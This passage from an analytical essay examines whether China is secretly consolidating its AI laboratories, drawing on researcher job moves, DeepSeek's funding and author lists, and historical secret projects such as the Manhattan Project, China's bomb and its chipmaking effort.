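| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent, reportedly around the same time | CIW |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba's Qwen team, March 2026 | His own company, Pragmatik Labs | OhmyNews, Fung |
| Wang Yunhe | Huawei, where he led the Pangu models | His own company, which makes agents | OhmyNews |
| Gu Quanquan | ByteDance, June 2026 | Reportedly a start-up | OhmyNews |

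Luo worked at Alibaba and then DeepSeek before joining Xiaomi, her third employer that trains large models. Xiaomi promoted her to its highest grade in September 2026.

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Guo, according to VietTimes, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. Alibaba reportedly offered to put him in charge of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one. Tencent hired an infrastructure specialist and the former head of a visual AI team from ByteDance's Seed division, and other Seed staff followed. Pang Tianyu's departure from Tencent after less than nine months looks fairly normal in this market.

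These moves also suggest that the state has not classified the work, since people leaving classified posts face a waiting period. It is not known how long Guo was between jobs, but three companies could apparently compete for him within months of the release of DeepSeek's latest work. He might still need permission to go abroad, but nothing in the reports suggests that the travel lists restrict which Chinese company a person may join.

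Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's main model family, Qwen, left after the company moved to reorganize his team. According to the Korean OhmyNews article *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다*, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business told the team he planned to split it into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text, images and speech. Lin announced his resignation the next day.

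In August, the former leader of Alibaba's Qwen AI model announced a new company, Pragmatik Labs, in Shanghai. He had suddenly resigned while managers were breaking up his team, and then had no public employer for five months, which could also have fit a move to a secret project. The company's backers include Tencent, the Shanghai Future-Oriented Industries Fund and two venture firms that reportedly put in $100 million each, according to Fung (2026), in *Former Alibaba Qwen AI model leader founds new AI company*.

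The Shanghai fund's involvement is evidence against the view that the state is already gathering researchers together. Judging by its name, it is a public fund of the city, and it helped the former head of Qwen set up another laboratory. The city fund may not know the central government's plans. But if the central government were about to merge the laboratories, it would have had reason to stop one of the country's best-known model builders from starting a new one, and nobody seems to have stopped him.

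Not everyone who leaves goes to a Chinese employer. In October 2026 a teenager who had joined Moonshot as an intern at 16, and co-written one of its main technical papers at 17, announced that he had left. He had applied to only two companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek. 盧 reports in *17歲天才少年離職月之暗面赴美 曾參與Kimi核心論文獲馬斯克大讚* that he told a researcher at Anthropic he was on his way to the San Francisco Bay Area, but denied that he was joining Anthropic. If he did leave China, at least one contributor to important published research could travel to the United States after the approval lists began, though an intern may not have been important enough to be on a list.

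### DeepSeek's expansion

On 25 June 2026 DeepSeek said in a recruitment notice on social media that it planned to at least double the staff of every department. The jobs included core AI research, deep learning and product management, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). In September it opened about 150 more positions for engineers with two to ten years of experience, Tao reported in Global Times (*DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, 2026).

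Most experienced engineers in this field already have jobs, many at ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. DeepSeek was therefore openly trying to hire from the companies it would supposedly be merging with.

This fits independent growth best, but it could also be preparation for a merger. In *AI 2027*, the merged project forms around one existing company, and a laboratory about to receive hundreds of people from its rivals would also need more managers, servers and office space. DeepSeek would be the obvious host if China followed that pattern. The recruitment notices do not rule this out, but they give it little support, because they invite individuals to apply and compare offers, whereas a host like the one in the scenario would receive teams.

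The other companies were making their own plans. Zhipu intended to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on its own pursuit of AGI, Semafor reported. On 21 November Yao Shunyu and his colleagues at Tencent spent two hours answering developers' questions on the American website Reddit. One asked why ByteDance and Moonshot seemed to be moving towards models with 3 or even 5 trillion parameters while Tencent's had about 700 billion. The team answered that well-made small models could beat larger ones and cost less, and that it planned to train larger models too, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元姚顺雨团队：Hy4 仍有很大改进空间，计划训练更大规模模型*. A merger would be meant to end this kind of duplication, with several companies using scarce chips on several very large models.

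### What DeepSeek's investors bought

DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money until June 2026, when it closed its first funding round of about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion). Liang Wenfeng contributed 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion, according to the CIW newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. JD.com, NetEase and the battery maker CATL also invested.

According to the article, DeepSeek raised the money because rivals were hiring its researchers. A private company that has never sold shares has no agreed value, so its employees cannot tell what their stock options are worth, while a ByteDance recruiter can offer them something definite. A funding round puts a price on the shares. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek raised billions of yuan partly to stop its staff from leaving for other Chinese laboratories, including Tencent, which was investing in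 DeepSeek and had reportedly just hired Wang from it. DeepSeek would not have this problem if the state could keep its staff in place.

Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* lists research and computing infrastructure as the planned uses of the money, so retaining staff was probably one of several motives for raising it.

Most investors got very little say. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly and received voting rights without the five-year restriction. This comes from The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.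 (Jawa Pos had named the chip industry's Big Fund as the state investor in May, before the round closed.)

The state fund put in about 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. At a valuation of more than $50 billion, that would buy roughly 0.3 percent of the company, while CIW puts Liang's control at about 84 percent. If votes follow shares, the fund could not outvote him. It might have negotiated special rights, such as a veto over a sale to foreigners, but no published account describes any. CIW also mentions a "seat" for the state, which may mean a place on the board or may be a figure of speech. Other reports mention only votes.

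The state fund has no reported power to choose whom DeepSeek hires or to send its researchers to another laboratory, and shareholders rarely have such powers. If officials wanted to move DeepSeek's researchers, they would probably talk to Liang directly. He would have reasons to listen regardless of the fund's 0.3 percent stake, because DeepSeek depends on officials for travel approvals and presumably for permission to list its shares. The investment does give the fund a regular role in the company's affairs and a lawful way to learn about its plans, which could be useful to a government only beginning to consider a merger.

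DeepSeek has continued to raise its own money. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company began talks on a second round within weeks, then suspended them in July after comments attributed to Liang spread online. DeepSeek had also begun preparing for a stock market listing, and by October it was raising money again. Investors who buy shares in DeepSeek expect it to own its models and keep the people who make them, so an order to hand either over to a state project would hurt them badly. The government could still give such an order, but Tencent would be among those hurt.

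### If the state began to merge the teams

The labour market would probably be one of the first things to change. A director who needed researchers from five companies for one long training run could not let ByteDance hire them away halfway through with higher salaries. The state would have to prevent this, perhaps by banning poaching among the leading laboratories or requiring official consent before certain people changed jobs. The companies might also freeze research hiring, because they would have little reason to build teams they were about to lose.

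None of the reports on these job moves mentions a ban on poaching or an order to freeze hiring. The reports are mostly business news, and a proper search of ministry and provincial documents might find a rule that the reporters missed. But if a ban existed in the spring of 2026, it did not stop three of the largest companies from trying to hire Guo.

A freeze on hiring researchers could be mistaken for a sign of a merger when it has an ordinary commercial cause. All of DeepSeek's 150 openings in September were for engineers rather than AI researchers, although its June notice had included research. Tao quotes an industry analyst who says that models have become similar in quality, so companies are competing to build better systems around them. DeepSeek may also have filled its research posts over the summer. A ban on poaching could have an economic motive too, if officials wanted to hold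 down salaries in an industry already losing money in price wars.

Group transfers would be stronger evidence than individual ones, though colleagues also change companies together for ordinary reasons, as several Seed staff did when they moved to Tencent. A commercial reason would be much harder to find if teams from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at the same state laboratory within a few weeks, especially if they gave up stock options to go. Staff on secondment would keep their options and, on paper, still work for their old companies.

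## What earlier secret national projects did with their scientists

No country is known to have merged its AI laboratories in secret. The best guide to how one might do so is how governments have treated scientists in other secret projects, especially the American effort to build the atomic bomb and China's current effort to build advanced chipmaking machines.

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists stopped publishing before they moved anywhere. German chemists split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, and this process, called fission, quickly became one of the most discussed subjects in science. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a scholarly article on the reaction to the discovery, describes the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

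Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham University, was one of the scientists who kept their work secret. In a 1979 interview (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*), he recalled wondering whether it was too dangerous to publish a calculation of how much uranium a chain reaction needs. His colleague Otto Frisch persuaded him that ordinary uranium would not make a practical bomb, so he saw no reason to withhold the paper. He and Frisch then worked out that a few pounds of the rare form uranium-235 would be enough. They put that result in a secret document for the British government and had it ready by mid-March 1940, according to Shifman (2020), in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*.

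In the United States, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journals in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. The US Army did not take charge of the bomb work until 1942, so for about two years the scientists withholding papers worked in scattered groups, not in a merged project. When Peierls visited America in 1942, he had to go to Columbia, Chicago, Virginia and Berkeley to meet the people working on different parts of the problem.

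The moves came later. Britain's separate project, Tube Alloys, merged with the American one in 1943, and Peierls, a professor at Birmingham, arrived in New York that December. He advised Kellex, the American company designing a plant to separate uranium-235, until it was too late to change the design. Around June 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the closed laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb under Robert Oppenheimer, a Berkeley professor. There he took over a group that Edward Teller had neglected. People from separate institutions had ended up working on one design under the same managers.

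Los Alamos was remote, and its residents could not travel freely. Peierls said that in return, Oppenheimer got General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, to let scientists inside the laboratory talk to each other about nearly everything except a few military details. All the scientific staff met once a week in the local cinema to hear about some part of the work. Before the move, Oppenheimer had met Peierls in front of a witness and warned that he was not allowed to tell Peierls everything he knew.

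The closed site guarded secrets, and it also let people who knew different things solve problems together. Such collaboration is also the main reason a merged AI project might want its researchers in one place. Some secrets still leaked through Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had come to America with Peierls and joined his group.

### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he came across recent foreign scientific journals. Articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flyorov concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and had classified the research, so he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet work.

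The lack of any American reply to Flyorov's own discovery also seems to have helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying so. The blog took the quotation from a book by the American physicist Herbert York, so it may not match Golovin's original words.

Flyorov reasoned well. The war had taken many physicists away from their usual research, which could explain why there were fewer papers, but it could not easily explain why a subject so widely written about in 1939 had vanished altogether.

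But he could not tell from the missing papers how large the programme was, or whether it was a single programme. When he wrote, much of the American work was still spread across groups on university campuses. The papers would have been missing whether or not the US government later merged those groups.

Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American atomic efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. This was before Flyorov's letter, which popular accounts tend to treat as the start of the Soviet bomb. *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, a Wilson Center collection of archive documents, attributes Stalin's small programme of late 1942 and early 1943 to both intelligence reports and pressure from his own scientists.

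German physicists may have had the same clue, missing papers. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) found hardly anything published on what the Axis powers knew. The physicists do not seem to have believed that a bomb was close, and people who are sure that a project is impossible can explain missing papers in other ways. Peierls said that the German physicists whom Britain interned in 1945 at first thought the news of the atomic bomb was a bluff, because they could not believe that the Americans would make such an enormous effort.

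### Lecture lists in wartime Germany

In September 1939 the German army took over an earlier uranium project and used its power to release drafted physicists from military service, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Scientists in Britain feared that the project was far ahead, partly because Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, had dropped out of sight. Shifman writes that this already troubled Peierls in early 1940.

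In the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls*, from 7 April 1985, Peierls says he decided during the war to "do my own intelligence" from publications. Every semester, the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls checked these lists and found practically all the German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects.

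Peierls had good reasons to trust the lists. A university could not easily announce a lecture by a professor who had left, because students and colleagues would notice. The lists also covered the whole country, so he did not have to rely on rumours about a few famous people. He knew that a similar list for Britain or the United States would have been full of gaps, though he added that atomic energy was not the only cause. Physicists there had also left for other war work, such as radar.

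The German lists showed that most physicists were present, so Peierls could rule out any crash programme that needed large numbers of them full-time. If most had been missing, he could not have told whether they were building bombs or radar sets.

He found exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing, and in one paper from Leipzig, where Heisenberg was a professor, a student thanked another physicist for his help. Heisenberg's absence was a real sign of secret work, but anyone who had looked only at him would have overestimated the size of the German project.

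Other evidence pointed the same way. Reginald Jones, who ran a British scientific intelligence unit, noticed that recent German journals were printing fission papers that should have been secret, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular history. Klaus Gottstein says that the German government dropped the bomb project in 1942 because it would have taken too long and cost too much in wartime. Historians dispute his sympathetic view of Heisenberg's motives, but the 1942 decision fits what Peierls saw. German scientists kept working on a small reactor until the war ended.

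The method has obvious limits:

- **A small project.** Twenty people can leave a field without making much difference to a national list.
- **Secret work in ordinary posts.** A professor can lecture on Tuesday morning and design weapons for the rest of the week.
- **New staff.** A project that trains young people who have never taught creates no gaps.
- **Delay.** A list from the spring cannot show who left in the summer.

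The first three matter a great deal for AI. DeepSeek's size in early 2025 suggests that a small team can train a leading model, whereas a bomb project needed large factories as well as physicists. Engineers at private companies also don't normally announce a lecture each semester, and outsiders have no equally complete list of who works on what at Alibaba or ByteDance.

Others soon joined Peierls in this work. Houghton's dissertation traces how governments came to assess a rival's scientists, laboratories and universities for national security. He dates this kind of intelligence to the Second World War and the atomic bomb.

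### The physicists who built China's bomb

Wang Ganchang was one of China's best-known physicists. He had led a group that discovered a new subatomic particle at the international nuclear research institute in Dubna, near Moscow. In 1961 officials asked him to join China's nuclear weapons programme. He took the name Wang Jing and stayed out of public view for about 17 years.

Deng Jiaxian, a younger theorist with an American doctorate, disappeared even earlier. In 1958 he told his wife that he was being transferred and could not say where or for how long. The Chinese public learned of his role only in 1986, shortly before he died. Many of the scientists moved to a closed base in Qinghai province. From late 1962, a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai coordinated the ministries, factories and institutes.

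These cases come close to the textbook picture of a secret project. People left their old institutes, worked at a remote site and stopped publishing, and even Wang's name disappeared. But some important scientists stayed visible, including Qian Xuesen, the leading figure in Chinese missile research, who remained a national celebrity. A government may prefer to leave a famous person in public because a sudden absence would attract attention.

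It is hard to tell what foreign intelligence agencies learned from the physicists' absence. Wang's colleagues at Dubna could easily have noticed that he no longer wrote or travelled, but the Soviet government had little need of this clue because it had helped China start its nuclear programme before relations broke down.

American analysts seem to have relied much more on photographs. In a secret estimate of August 1964, since declassified, they concluded from overhead images that a site at Lop Nur in western China was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months, but they doubted that China would have enough material for a bomb to test there before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October. The bomb used uranium, while the analysts had mainly been looking for plutonium. Knowing that Wang had disappeared would have supported their existing belief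 that China had a weapons programme, but they could not have inferred the date or the material from it.

After 1966, a gap in a Chinese scientist's publications became almost useless as evidence of secret work. During the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political upheaval, most Chinese scientific journals stopped publishing and officials sent many researchers to do manual work. A physicist who had stopped publishing might therefore have been designing warheads or working on a farm.

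### The chipmaking machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. People close to the project called it China's version of the Manhattan Project, according to the Reuters report, which Daily Sabah republished in full as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

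The title of Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) can mislead, because the engineers are working on a machine that would make chips for many purposes, including AI, and are not training a shared model. The project is still the closest comparison available for how today's Chinese government runs a secret technical project.

In 2019 China began aggressively recruiting chip experts working abroad. According to policy documents reviewed by Reuters, it offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The project especially sought Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. Two ASML employees said Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

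Those engineers knew how ASML's machines worked in practice, and Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Chinese laboratories could buy old parts at auction, but they needed people who understood those parts. This evidence for the value of tacit knowledge is about as direct as a secret project is likely to provide.

One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the Shenzhen laboratory, he recognized former ASML colleagues who also had aliases and was told to use them. A second person confirmed to Reuters that recruits received fake IDs to hide their identities from other workers. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or even that they were there.

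Huawei sent employees to offices, factories and research centres around China. Many of those on semiconductor teams slept at work and could not go home during the working week. Teams with more sensitive tasks also had limited access to phones. A separate group of about 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt components while a camera filmed each person's desk.

The government runs the project, but Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on the project's progress. According to state media, the broader semiconductor strategy is run by Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi Jinping and head of the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission.

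This arrangement suggests that the government could have one company coordinate the others in a consolidated AI project, without a new ministry or a famous state laboratory at its centre. Outsiders might mistake that company's requests for part of ordinary business partnerships, particularly if it already supplied the others with chips or cloud computing.

Huawei also differed from Los Alamos in keeping its teams apart. One of Reuters' sources said the teams did not know what the others were working on. That may suit a machine whose light source, mirrors and other parts can go to separate groups. It would probably suit model training less well, because a problem in the data, the code or the chips can ruin a run, so somebody has to look at all three.

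The project also left public traces. Lin Nan, formerly head of light-source technology at ASML, joined the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His team filed eight patents on extreme-ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun advertised online for lithography researchers, offering "uncapped" salaries to those with doctorates. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing light sources in parallel. Anyone who expected a secret project to leave no public traces would have dismissed these as normal research.

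Most of the account rests on anonymous sources. Two people described the prototype, a third supported parts of what they said about the organization, and four people familiar with Huawei's operations described the company's wider role. Semafor and Asia Times repeated Reuters' reporting without independently confirming it. The public patents, job advertisements and policy documents make the story more credible but cannot confirm the false names or the sleeping arrangements.

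If Reuters is right, the prototype existed for most of a year before any news organization revealed it, even though the larger effort involved thousands of people. That weakens the argument that reporters would have heard if China were merging its AI teams. AI researchers would probably be harder to hide. A retired engineer in the Netherlands can leave for China without colleagues asking where he works now, but people would expect a 30-year-old who has just turned down an offer from ByteDance to have another job. Even so, the lack of news is only limited evidence against a merger.

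### When staff evidence misleads

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a government can hide a large project without making its scientists disappear. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and expanded its programme soon afterwards. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Its researchers and institutes both had believable civilian roles.

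Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they greatly underestimated its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France.

Peierls's method would have worked badly here, because a microbiologist at a vaccine institute was in her normal place and apparently working on her normal subject. A secret AI project would have similar cover, since training a model for the state looks much like training the next version of a chatbot. Pasechnik's defection also shows that secret work doesn't always bring a travel ban. The Soviet state let him go to France to do business, even though he knew some of its most dangerous secrets.

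Scientists can also disappear from public view for reasons unrelated to a secret project. Chinese anti-corruption investigators can hold people for months while little information is made public, and an official explanation may come much later. Li Ning, a leading expert on animal cloning at China Agricultural University, disappeared from scientific life when authorities detained him in 2014. In 2020, a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for embezzling research money.

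During those years, an outside observer could have noticed that Li no longer appeared at conferences and wrongly inferred that Li was doing secret biology research. An arrest usually differs from an assignment in that one person loses posts and titles while colleagues continue working. But investigators sometimes detain several people from the same institution, so even a small group of absences needs checking against disciplinary notices.

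### What the projects had in common

The table compares what happened to the staff of the four secret projects. It leaves out Germany, which never built a programme on this scale.

| Project | Staff from several employers | Moves in groups | Silence in publication | One command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Universities, companies and a British team | To Los Alamos and other sites | Nearly complete on fission, from 1940 | US Army, from 1942 |
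| China's nuclear weapons | Research institutes, universities and industry | To Qinghai and other closed sites | Long silence for many participants | Committee under Zhou Enlai |
| China's chipmaking machines | Huawei, state institutes and former ASML staff | To Shenzhen and other Huawei sites | Partial; some patents appeared | Government, with Huawei coordinating |
| Soviet biological weapons | Largely Biopreparat's own institutes | Some purpose-built sites | Partial; civilian research was the cover | State control through Biopreparat and the military |

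The most consistent feature of these projects was a single command, but outsiders can rarely see this while a project is secret. It is easier to observe scientists being assigned across employers or relocated in groups. Both practices were prominent in the three projects that had to combine knowledge from different institutions, as a merger of the leading private laboratories would also have to do. Biopreparat had less reason to borrow rivals' staff because it could build and staff its own institutes.

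A halt in publishing is a less dependable sign of a secret project than the Flyorov story suggests. Publication on fission stopped almost entirely, but the chipmaking project seems to hide only its core work while associated institutes file patents. American physicists also stopped publishing about two years before the army took over, so the halt began as a security measure and only later accompanied a merger.

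Limits on foreign travel did not distinguish any of the four projects from ordinary secrecy. Wartime governments already controlled most travel abroad, and Peierls crossed the Atlantic several times for work on the bomb. Very few Chinese citizens could leave the country in the 1960s, whatever they worked on. Reuters mentions no limit on foreign travel by the chip engineers. Their work was classified, so they probably needed permission, as people in any other classified post would. Two of Reuters' sources said that some recruits with foreign citizenship received Chinese passports and kept their foreign nationality.

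The Soviet Union is the clearest example of travel controls without a secret national project. *Love and Physics* (2019), a book about Peierls and his Russian wife, describes how the government required special permission to go abroad from 1922 and had banned foreign travel completely by 1934–35. In 1933 it gave the physicist George Gamow permission to attend a conference in Brussels but at first refused his wife. After senior politicians intervened, both left and never came back. The next year, the government revoked the passport of Pyotr Kapitza, a physicist who worked in Cambridge and had come home for a holiday.

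The Soviet government kept Kapitza in the country because he was a valuable scientist and because Gamow had not come back after it let him leave with his wife. An observer might have taken Kapitza's case as a sign that Stalin was collecting physicists for a secret weapon, but nobody had yet discovered fission, and the Soviet bomb programme was more than eight years away.

Limits on leaving the workplace are stronger evidence of a national project than limits on foreign travel. Scientists at Los Alamos could not come and go freely, and Huawei's chip engineers reportedly could not go home during the week. Such rules are expensive and unpleasant, so a government has little reason to impose them just to stop someone from emigrating. But they may also be ordinary security at a single closed site, and would suggest a merger only if the people living there came from different laboratories. The reports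 about DeepSeek and Alibaba concern trips out of China, and none describes researchers from the two companies living at a shared site.

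## How outsiders can track where Chinese AI researchers work

Peierls could check German physicists against nationwide lecture lists. For Chinese AI, the nearest equivalent is the author list in a company's technical report on a new model. Each list covers only one company, but it can name hundreds of people, most of whom have never been mentioned in a newspaper.

DeepSeek's author lists are especially useful because the company puts an asterisk beside the names of people who have left. It did this in its R1 report in January 2025 and was still doing it in 2026.

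### DeepSeek's author lists in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model DeepSeek released in April, lists 270 people under research and engineering, ten with asterisks. CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek*, a Vietnamese article that relays the South China Morning Post, gives the same total and compares it with 212 in early December. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, the research list had grown to about 465 names, nine with asterisks.

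Most of the core authors are still at DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) identifies four people who were core contributors both to R1 and to an earlier DeepSeek paper. One of them, Guo Daya, went to ByteDance. The other three were on the September list without asterisks, as was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. CafeF describes Liang as almost entirely absent from the media since early 2025, but he may simply be working and avoiding journalists.

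An asterisk shows that someone has left, but not where they went. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) gives the next employer for three of the ten people marked in April: Guo; Wang Bingxuan, who joined Tencent; and Ruan Chong, who became chief scientist at the self-driving company DeepRoute. A researcher the state had moved to a secret project might also get an asterisk and then never reappear. Someone on secondment might not get one, because they would still work for DeepSeek. DeepSeek decides whom to mark, and outsiders cannot check its choices.

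Names can also disappear without an asterisk, and about 20 researchers on the April list seem to be missing from the September one. But six of them had only moved to the list of business and compliance staff, and a few others had probably started writing their names differently. For example, "M.Y Xu" in the April list may be Mingyu Xu in the September one. About eight of the 260 names remain unexplained. If DeepSeek had stopped listing people who transferred to a state laboratory, a large transfer would probably have left more names missing, but a small one could be among these eight.

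DeepSeek's author list also gained roughly 200 names in five months. Open recruitment is the obvious explanation, but a merger with DeepSeek as host would also add many names at once. Outsiders can check whether the new names appear in earlier reports from rivals such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which also publish author lists. If forty of the newcomers had worked on Moonshot's last model, open recruitment would be a poor explanation. Matching names requires care, because the September list includes two people called Yao Li, two called Xinyu Yang and two called Zhixuan Chen. About 16 people are listed with initials instead of a full name, roughly the same share as in April, so DeepSeek does not seem to have begun hiding its staff.

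The author lists cannot show whether ties to state laboratories are increasing. DeepSeek's reports name the company but give no affiliations for individual authors, so an engineer with a second post at Peng Cheng Laboratory would be listed like everyone else. Smaller research papers by the same people would be a better source, since conferences usually ask authors where they work. But a second affiliation may only mean that someone is finishing a doctorate.

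### Reconstructing careers

In a study published by Stanford's Hoover Institution in April 2025, Zegart and Johnston used the author lists of DeepSeek's first five papers to find out where the company's researchers had come from. The papers had 223 authors. In February 2025, they looked these authors up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and traced their careers through the institutions listed on their papers. They reviewed 211 people and found affiliations for 201.

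Of the 201 people, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. By 2025, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. The 31 people who contributed to all five papers are the study's "Key Team".

Zegart and Johnston also found that 53 researchers had been connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its 153 affiliated institutions. This figure does not show that the state runs DeepSeek, because it covers whole careers and includes anyone who took a doctorate at an academy institute and then left for a private company.

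Some of the career histories in the study are probably wrong. The current American employers include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models for a firm in Hangzhou. The study also shows Liang moving between China and the United States several times, whereas the usual account is that he went from Zhejiang University to a Chinese hedge fund. OpenAlex compiles its profiles automatically and can merge people who have the same name. A few dozen such mistakes would not change the broad finding that most of the staff trained in China, but they would undermine a search for ten people who had quietly joined a state institute.

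In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covers seven papers, including the V4 report, and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The Key Team still had 31 members, but that count doesn't show that the most important people all stayed, because the V4 list includes people marked with asterisks as having left, and Guo had contributed to all of the first five papers. The team's membership or the data may also have changed, since the original study put the team's median citation count at 501 and the update puts it at roughly 700 for the same year.

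### The NeurIPS dispute

Conferences are where foreign researchers are most likely to notice that a Chinese colleague has stopped turning up. But in 2026, a dispute over sanctions gave many Chinese scientists a separate reason to stay away from NeurIPS, due to be held in Sydney in December.

On 23 March the conference organizers published a handbook that linked to a broad American database of sanctioned organizations, implying that these organizations and their collaborators could not take part. According to The Wire China (2026), the database includes dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior Chinese researchers resigned from roles at the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed.

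The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, went further. In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications to fund trips to the conference and redirected the money to domestic meetings and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars. It also stopped recognizing papers that the conference accepts this year.

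The organizers apologized the same day and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter. They said the rule applied only to one US Treasury list. American sanctions as a whole are broader and also affect companies such as Huawei and DJI, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

A drop in the number of Chinese researchers going to Sydney could be caused by the boycott, the need for travel approval or secret work. The boycott should mostly affect university scientists, who depend on outside grants and official recognition of their papers, whereas Alibaba can pay for its own engineers' flights. A drop only among senior staff at private laboratories would therefore suggest travel limits or secrecy, without showing which.

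Attendance is also hard to measure. A conference programme lists each paper's authors, but one co-author can present work by twenty people who stayed in Hangzhou. If Chinese scientists submit their papers elsewhere, talent counts based on NeurIPS, such as Carnegie's, will show a decline even if everyone still works in the same place.

### Other public traces

**Job advertisements** show what an employer is planning. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's postings suggested one of its core units would be a team building "harnesses", software that turns a model into an agent. The company had hired Cui Tianyi, formerly of the trading firm Jane Street, and a Tianyi Cui is on both of the 2026 author lists. But an advertisement cannot show whether anyone took the job, so the September author list is much better evidence that people joined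 than DeepSeek's June recruitment notice.

Professional profiles show job changes quickly but incompletely. Lin Junyang and two colleagues announced on X that they were leaving Alibaba's Qwen team within about a day of a model launch, according to Telepolis' *Wielki eksodus specjalistów. To koniec chińskich postępów?*. None of them gave a reason. People who have just joined a secret project, unlike those seeking investors or a new job, have no good reason to post such news. LinkedIn, the obvious place to check where an American engineer works, closed its Chinese service in 2023.

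**Patents** name the inventors and the organization that owns the rights. A joint application from a DeepSeek engineer and a state laboratory would be good evidence that they had worked together. Patents were also among the few public traces of the chipmaking project. But China normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing, and it keeps defence patents secret. AI companies may also prefer not to patent a training method, because a patent has to explain how the invention works.

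**Company filings** show more about owners than about staff. CafeF reports that in April the business database Qichacha showed that Liang's stake in DeepSeek had risen from 1 to 34 percent. 冯 writes that DeepSeek's staff have share options, but that public ownership records show no clear vehicle for holding them. Since these records don't clearly show even employees' shares, they are unlikely to show which state institute an engineer has been lent to.

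**Journalists' sources** can reveal things that never appear in public documents, such as DeepSeek's passport rule. They can also explain patterns that would otherwise look suspicious. Few departures from DeepSeek have come to light since its first funding round, as one would expect if the state had banned poaching. 冯 gives a more ordinary explanation. Long-serving staff hold valuable options in a company worth more than 500 billion yuan, and Liang asked investors, including Tencent, not to poach his people. He told them that keeping the team stable was a core interest he could not give up.

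Suppose DeepSeek lent 30 researchers to a state laboratory for a year and told them to keep quiet. The table lists what each type of trace would most likely show.

| Trace | What outsiders would probably see |
|---|---|
| Author lists | No change, since the researchers still work for DeepSeek |
| Conferences | A few absences, easy to blame on the boycott or the travel limits |
| Job advertisements | Perhaps some openings for replacements |
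| Professional profiles | Less posting, or nothing at all |
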